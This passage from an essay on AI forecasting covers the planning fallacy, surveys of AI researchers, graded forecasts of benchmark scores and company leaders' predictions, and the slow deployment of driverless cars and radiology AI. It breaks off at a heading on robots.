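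People may ignore their past delays because they explain them away. Students who finished the tutorial late rated the causes they gave as more temporary, and more specific to that type of work, than students who finished on time rated theirs. McCarthy's complaint that the Dartmouth participants had come at different times is the same type of explanation, and it gave him no reason to expect the next project to be slow.

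In the last experiment, 123 other students each predicted when one student from the first group would finish the tutorial. They knew the deadline and that student's own prediction, and each also saw the student's plans, past record or both. Their predictions were too pessimistic, averaging 8.5 days when the actual average was 6.8, and were no more accurate than those of the students doing the work. The students predicting for others mentioned possible problems about four times as often as those predicting for themselves.

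### How well the finding has held up

*Backward planning*, a paper on whether people predict better by working back from the goal, cites later studies that found the same tendency to underestimate time in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated the time needed to overhaul equipment in power stations. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, reports that Buehler later followed hundreds of business students through long group projects. Their predictions were even more optimistic when they made them together, which is a reason to be wary of dates that a project team has agreed on.

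Researchers disagree about the cause of the bias. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, consider it robust "at least for familiar tasks", but they describe a rival theory that people do consult their past experience and misremember how long tasks took. If that is right, reminding people of earlier projects won't help unless someone kept records.

### Listing the parts

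If people picture a smooth plan and leave things out, listing the parts of a task, which psychologists call "unpacking", should lengthen their estimates. In 2004 Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that the effect depends on which parts of a task the question mentions. They asked 152 students at the University of Trento how long it would take to format a dictionary entry to match a printed copy. A question that mentioned italics and bold type, which are quick to add, produced shorter estimates than a question that mentioned no details. A question that mentioned special phonetic characters produced the longest estimates, though they were not reliably longer than those for the question with no details.

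Another 101 students imagined getting ready for a date after a run. Those reminded of an early step, taking off their running clothes, gave longer estimates than those reminded of a late one, putting on the outfit they had chosen. The researchers think people imagine the steps after the one they are reminded of in more detail than the steps before it. In a third study, mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

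Other results are also mixed. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, found that breaking up a to-do list did not reduce the bias among online workers, although one null result in a minor journal is weak evidence. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reported that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance. Uncertainty about human-level AI comes mostly from missing knowledge, so if Carney is right, listing the remaining problems might not make forecasters more cautious.

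The effect of such a list would depend on its content. A forecaster who lists three problems that researchers are about to solve may expect AI sooner than one who makes no list. Forecasters also can't list obstacles they haven't foreseen.

### Thinking one knows how it works

People also overrate how well they understand mechanisms. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of ordinary devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how each one worked. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain, and the ratings fell more for devices than for facts or the plots of films.

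This could contribute to the possibility inference. Someone who has heard that the brain is a mechanism, or that a neural network learns from examples, may feel that they know roughly how to build an intelligent machine and that only the details remain. But Rozenblit and Keil measured how well people thought they understood existing things, not how long they expected an invention to take. An experiment could easily adapt their method by asking people when a goal will be reached, before and after they try to explain how researchers would reach it.

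### From one's own task to a whole field

The planning fallacy fits some early AI predictions well. In the Dartmouth proposal, a group estimated its own summer's work and controlled the plan, though not who turned up. The fallacy fits Simon's chess forecast less well. The thesis students took 1.6 times as long as they expected. If Simon's ten years had been wrong by the same ratio, a computer would have become champion in about 1974, but it took until 1997, so an ordinary planning error would explain only a small part of his mistake.

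A student can look up how long earlier essays took, but forecasters had no record of how long it takes to build human-level AI, because nobody had built it when these forecasts were made. They have to use the record of another technology instead, and fission and fusion would suggest very different dates. Buehler and colleagues point out that even with everyday tasks, it can be hard to decide which past experiences are similar enough to use.

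A forecaster of a whole field also controls very little of the work. An AI researcher does a tiny share of it and watches the rest, so is partly like the student with a tutorial to finish and partly like the outsiders, who overestimated how long the student would take. The experiments therefore don't show whether to expect forecasts about the field to be too early or too late. The early dates that AGI researchers gave are consistent with the experiments, but also with self-selection.

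The result on accuracy applies better to AI forecasts. Adding twenty years to every forecast might correct an average bias, but it would not help anyone tell a good forecast from a bad one.

### Two questions about the same machine

Surveys of AI researchers ask about AI itself, so their results don't have to be carried over from everyday tasks. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series of these surveys, which includes experiments on question wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

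The survey asked 1,714 respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. It assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of people are unlikely to explain a large gap in their answers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

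The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. The table includes the two earlier surveys.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates should be close together. An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself one complicated task, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. If anything, the occupations should come first, since some tasks people can do are not part of any job.

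Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have answered about adoption despite being told not to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes that mistake when it states that the occupations estimate requires economic deployment.

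Another possible reason resembles unpacking. Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an existing job that they thought would be among the last to go, most often one in computing and mathematics, their own line of work. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date than someone who has thought only about "every task".

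This would be the survey's best evidence for something like the possibility inference, because it would mean people expect AI sooner when they consider it in the abstract. But the two sets of questions differed in several ways, so the survey can't show which difference mattered. To test this explanation, a survey could ask a random half of the people who receive the tasks question about the four jobs first.

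### A year or a probability

The survey also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that an event would have happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within certain numbers of years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers before any curve-fitting.

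| Question | People asked for years | People asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For every task, the typical person asked for years gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while the typical person asked for probabilities gave a 30% chance by the same date. Curves fitted to the answers put the 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, but Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question gives more accurate answers.

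One possible explanation is that people asked for a year assume the machine will be built and think only about when, while people asked for a probability are reminded that it may not be built in time. The survey did not test this.

Answers varied even more between respondents than between question wordings. Adamczewski combined the tasks and occupations answers and found that the middle half of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. In the occupations answers alone, he found that one cluster of people put the chance by the end of this century near 0% and another put it near 100%.

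The survey also provided a third way to estimate when AI will reach human-level performance. It asked researchers how much of the distance to that level their own area had covered since they began working in it. In the October 2025 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues extrapolated those rates and got a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation. However, the calculation assumes a steady pace, and 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. It also covers one area of AI at a time, and the slowest area could delay human-level performance overall.

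Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that a 2024 survey was complete and its results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog listed none in May 2026. The tasks date dropped 13 years between 2022 and 2023 in answers to identical questions, so a change of wording cannot explain it. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Because it was a working product rather than an argument that AI is possible, respondents had good reason to treat it as evidence of how fast AI was progressing.

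## Forecasts of AI capabilities that have come due

Most forecasts of human-level AI are still open. But since 2021 forecasters have also predicted how well AI systems would do on particular tests a year or two later, and many of those dates have passed. These resolved forecasts show whether forecasters expected too much or too little progress, at least on questions with a clear answer.

### Steinhardt's contest

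In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best AI scores on four tests. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). They forecast the scores for June of each year from 2022 to 2025, giving probabilities for the whole range of possible scores. The table shows their central forecasts for the first year.

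| Test | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics competitions) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures altered to fool a program) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had thought the scores actually reached on MATH and MMLU very unlikely. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even that forecast surprisingly fast. He also paid for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a special interest in AI. The group saw only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026.

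The timing exaggerated the first miss. Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, came out on the day the forecasts resolved. Had they resolved a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the forecasters predicted only 21% for June 2023, and the best score by then was 69.6%.

When Steinhardt's group first released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond what machine learning could do. This is the opposite inference, that a goal must be distant because the first scores are low. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested checking how fast scores had risen on earlier tests. On one, Lambada, they had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it, so a very low first score was poor evidence that high scores were a long way off.

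Some forecasters did much better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast the June 2023 results on MATH and MMLU, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) shows that both fell near the middle of his range. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that simply combining two published methods should give about 74%.

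Steinhardt had also published his reasons. He expected larger models, more training on mathematical text and better step-by-step reasoning to raise the MATH score, and most of the improvements he listed happened. He forgot that larger models would usually also get more general training data.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

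The organisers could later score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
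| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the cut-off for gold, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). A year later AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had achieved perfect scores.

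A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance has not made a mistake if it happens once, but four such surprises together look much worse. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500. But they were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. The tournament is therefore better evidence that people underestimated one general method than that they made four separate errors. The comparison between the groups also rests on few people, as only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI.

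The same tournament produced large errors in the other direction. Participants expected too much of green technology:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Engineers already knew how to do both, so these forecasts fit the possibility inference better than any of the participants' AI forecasts do. The participants may also have trusted companies' plans for new plants, which would be a different mistake. In either case, they had no general tendency to expect new technology to arrive later than it did.

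Some of their reasons for caution came from the history of AI. Teams arguing for late dates for human-level AI noted that past forecasts of advanced AI had been poor and that Kurzweil and others had been wrong. They also mentioned unforeseen obstacles and the possibility that the last part would be the hardest. These are fair reasons to doubt an early date for human-level AI, but they have little bearing on a mathematics test on which the best score had just risen from 7% to 50%. One participant had read Steinhardt's first results and took them as a warning "to not underestimate future progress".

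The tournament's forecasts for more general AI have not come due. They concerned a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems typical of job interviews and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The median date for such a system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts.

AI forecasters have not always been too cautious, even in recent years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the researchers' predictions "just right" overall. ChatGPT was already writing school essays, but folding laundry and mastering the game Angry Birds were still unsolved. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks covered by the first survey. Most of the large underestimates came after language models began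 improving quickly at many things at once.

### Faster forecasters and faster progress

A survey that opened at the end of 2024 attracted people who expected rapid progress. Half of its 421 respondents thought that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

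| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey respondents' near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly due to a result announced while the survey was open. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, but within weeks OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who answered before the announcement. Later respondents gave higher forecasts, and the final median combined both groups.

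Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Some people who expect it later also expect high test scores but doubt that the scores measure progress towards human-level AI, and checking forecasts of test scores can't settle whether they do.

By 2026 even people who expected fast AI progress had underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts and other people's. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. He judged that superforecasters and the general public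 had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less.

Todd traced part of his error to thinking in percentage points. On a test where AI improves steadily, he argued, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. On MATH, for example, the 2021 forecasters expected the score to less than double in the first year, but it doubled almost three times. Todd had also been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

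In 2023 Jessica Taylor challenged language models to write 20 words with a set pattern of repetitions. *2025 in AI predictions* records her forecast that they might solve that exact puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at a similar one that people find easy. She later marked the forecast as false and said she had underestimated the models.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters did poorly at predicting AI's progress in research mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. According to Todd, AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median forecast of about 2054.

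A more recent panel of 339 experts was closer. Its median forecast, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance were the same each year, that would imply about 6% in the first year. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

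The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and confirmed it the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that, a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

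Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insights. This was reasonable, but either the obstacle he expected didn't exist or the methods already raising test scores overcame it.

At least one outsider got the direction right. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make this sort of progress in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

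### Company leaders' short dates

Heads of AI companies have often missed in the other direction. The table gives five of their best-known claims.

| Made | Who | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Graded a miss, but disputable |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "writing 90% of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed |
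| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve months | March 2026 | Missed |
| April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | "Maybe half the development" on one project done by AI within a year | April 2026 | Too vague to score |

Amodei made his two predictions at the Council on Foreign Relations. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took the first to mean 90% of all code written by anyone. Six months after the predictions, a columnist at The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the first one, and Claude gave it an F. A chatbot's grade is weak evidence, but other figures also suggest the prediction was wrong. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* reports that AI wrote about 25% of new code at Google in late 2024 and about 30% at Microsoft by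 mid-2025. Neither figure dates from the deadlines, but a jump from 30% to 90% across the whole industry in a few months is hard to believe.

Amodei later said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, and then qualified that claim. His original prediction was not limited to particular companies. He may have forecast fairly well what AI could do for a well-equipped team but forecast deployment poorly, by assuming that everyone else would use it the same way within months.

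Zuckerberg's prediction was more hedged. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes him as saying "probably" and "maybe" about a single project, so outsiders cannot measure whether the forecast came true.

AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that uses two AI models to check its verdicts, graded the claims by Musk and Altman as misses. Musk's claim is hard to test because he named no task. Whether Altman's was a miss depends on what counts as joining the workforce, since programmers were already paying for coding agents in large numbers by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the site had graded five forecasts, four of them as misses, but it picks the most prominent predictions it can find, so its totals can't be used to judge forecasters in general.

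Todd was kinder to the company leaders. He thought that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Even by that rule, results would typically have taken up to three times as long as the leaders said. The leaders also had an interest in giving early dates, as Arthur Samuel did at IBM, because a company raising billions of dollars benefits if investors expect results soon. Their claims are therefore weak evidence that they mistook "possible" for "reasonably easy".

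### How *AI 2027* graded itself

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was an unusually specific forecast of fast AI progress. It describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and produce superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%.

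AI 2027's predictions for 2025 varied widely in accuracy. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research when the scenario began, which left that prediction well behind schedule.

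Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions by category, which gives 65%. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which mostly kept pace. They preferred to average by category because they thought computing power was less central. This choice made their own forecast look worse, which is some reason to trust the grading.

The AI Futures Project became more cautious during 2025, but its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of the numbers for 2026 in the project's *AI 2027* scenario have also turned out too low. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

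### Why tests are favourable ground

Forecasters predicting scores on a test can extend the trend in past scores, and many would have done well to do only that. Across all the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did no better than the rule.

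Tests also help companies improve their models. If a computer can check the answer to a problem, a company can have a model attempt it many times and train the model on the attempts that succeed. Yudkowsky thought the methods behind the Riemann proof would make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier scores to extrapolate from, but Lean can check whether a proof of it is correct.

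Even on tests, a trend can reach a limit. *AI 2027* and forecasters in the 2025 survey both predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tried had together solved only 87% of the problems, which left little room above the best single model's 81%.

Forecasts of AI measures other than benchmark scores have erred in both directions. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The main exception is revenue, which forecasters underestimated by almost half, but revenue depends on customers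 as well as on what models can do.

The choice of tests probably also makes results more likely to exceed forecasts. Researchers seldom build a test that they expect AI to fail for decades, because they could not use it to compare models. They choose tasks that current models do badly but might soon do well.

### A different case from McCarthy's

These results contradict any claim that people always expect AI too soon. They are weaker evidence about the observation credited to McCarthy, because by August 2022 forecasters of MATH scores had considerable evidence about how soon progress would come, apart from evidence that it was possible. A working method had just solved half the problems, and Steinhardt could list several known ways to improve it. The task was within development range, in the terms of McCarthy's 1973 memo. Forecasters had good reason to expect rapid progress, but many did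 not expect it.

The forecasts made in 2021 are closer to McCarthy's case, since the best model then solved only 7% of the problems. Few people doubted that a machine could eventually do competition mathematics, but most did not expect it soon. The general public in Todd's comparison, who knew much less about the trends, did not expect it soon either. If knowing that something is possible strongly pulled everyone towards early dates, both groups should have predicted early dates. It may still have had a small effect that other reasons for caution outweighed.

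A working method does not guarantee fast progress. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air existed in 2022, but the experts' forecast for the amount captured in 2024 was 60 times the actual figure. To capture another million tonnes, companies have to find customers, pay for plants and build them, whereas the best score on a mathematics test can jump on the day a company releases one better model.

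## From a working demonstration to ordinary use

When engineers show a machine working, people often expect to be using it soon, which is another form of the possibility inference. A demonstration shows that a machine can do a task at least once under chosen conditions, but not how often it fails, what it costs to run or who is liable for its mistakes. For years, engineers have been demonstrating driverless cars, robots and software that reads medical scans, and in each case well-informed people expected ordinary use much too soon.

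### Driverless cars

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich rode in a van that drove itself 20 kilometres along a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, mentioned the drive in January 2018, when he published a long list of predictions with dates attached. He wrote that researchers had spent the next thirty years mostly on the driving and very little on the rest of a taxi driver's job, such as picking up and dropping off passengers.

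DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a series of races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 it offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant managed just over seven. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007, six completed a 60-mile course of mock city streets with other traffic. A forecaster in 2007 therefore had evidence that driverless cars were possible and that progress was fast. But the races measured how far a car could get on a closed course, whereas a taxi company needs to know how often its cars will hit someone.

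Company leaders were soon promising self-driving cars to the public. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have access to them within five years. Ford said in 2016 that by 2021 it would build a car for taxi fleets with no steering wheel or pedals. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reported that of twenty such predictions current in 2017, 18 had come due and none of those had come true. He doesn't count a car as self-driving if it can get help from a remote human, so a more lenient judge might credit the companies with some late arrivals.

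Accidents set several companies back. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona, and two years later Uber sold its self-driving division. Cruise, owned by General Motors, led the field in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and closed it in December 2024.

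Waymo, a sister company of Google, is now far ahead of its American competitors. It provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and was operating in 15 US cities by October 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had about 4,000 cars that month and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

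For people who live in the districts Waymo serves, driverless cars are in ordinary use, but they still account for a very small part of all driving. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses figures from the state regulator to show that Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate they would cover 133 million miles in a year, about 0.04% of the more than 300 billion miles covered by all vehicles in the state.

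The service also grows one district at a time. In late October 2026, Waymo announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles across five markets, which let passengers in Nashville reach the zoo (Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo needed the California regulator's approval before it could carry paying passengers in Sacramento and San Diego, and got it in August (Sinkewicz (2026), *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). It has also had to retreat at times. After several safety incidents, it took its cars off freeways in May 2026 and did not start putting them back until the end of July.

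It is also unclear whether the business can make money. Alphabet, which owns Waymo, does not publish Waymo's results separately, but the division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars had no passenger for 47.9% of the miles they drove in California that quarter. A company that is expanding quickly may accept such losses for years, so they don't prove that robotaxis can't make money. But removing the driver has not yet made taxis cheap to run, which was a large part of the original promise.

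### Rare situations

In 2018 a reporter asked Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and prominent supporter of self-driving cars, whether the cars could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if they had never seen one. Ng thought many could, at least on a pedestrian crossing. But he suggested that instead of building AI to solve the pogo stick problem, the industry should work with government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate". In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Brooks answered that if governments could change everyone's behaviour so easily, they could immediately prevent most road deaths with the cars people already had.

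A large fleet meets rare events every day. Waymo handles many of them by having the car stop and request guidance from staff in a control centre. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested human confirmation that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had enough staff for isolated problems, and said the arrangement had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions.

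Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed the cars needed such help every few miles. The California figures suggest they need it much less often. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, or about four per hundred rides and one every 200 miles. The count may leave out advice staff give to a moving car. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so for now Waymo needs more helpers as its cars drive more miles.

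It takes a long time to show that a driverless fleet is safe, even if it is. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death. By a standard statistical rule, a fleet would have to drive about three times that distance, or 240 million miles, without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no more dangerous than those drivers. At its recent mileage in California, Waymo would need nearly two years to drive that far. Minor collisions are common enough to show a trend sooner. Waymo reported 201 in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% further.

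### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hinton's capability forecast was about accuracy, and on some narrow tasks he was soon right. In November 2017 a group at Stanford published CheXNet, a neural network trained on about 100,000 chest X-rays. They tested it against four radiologists on recognising pneumonia in 420 images, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low, partly because radiologists often disagree about which X-rays show pneumonia.

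A year later John Zech and his colleagues tested similar networks on X-rays from other hospitals. In three of five comparisons, a network did significantly worse on these X-rays than on new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data. They also found that a network could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the others', so a network could raise its score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. The Stanford test could not have revealed this problem, because its images all came from the same source as the training data.

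Later systems have done well in real clinics. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening enrolled more than 100,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. For the other half, software first estimated each woman's risk, and only the riskiest images went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. With the software, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers.

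Demand for radiologists appears to have grown since Hinton spoke, contrary to what his advice implied. In a 2025 article for the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reported that American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Yet American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton gave his advice.

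Most of the products look for one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice anything abnormal. Reading images also took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a study at three hospitals. They spent much of the rest supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. Someone has to sign the report and take legal responsibility for it, and some malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. When software saves time, hospitals can use that time to scan more patients.

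Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is fair about the capability, but his advice depended on a forecast of deployment. An American doctor who began specialising in radiology in 2016 would have finished in about 2021 and entered a profession with too few people. But that doctor may still be working in 2050, so nine years of rising demand don't show whether the whole career was a good choice.

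### Robots in factories and homes

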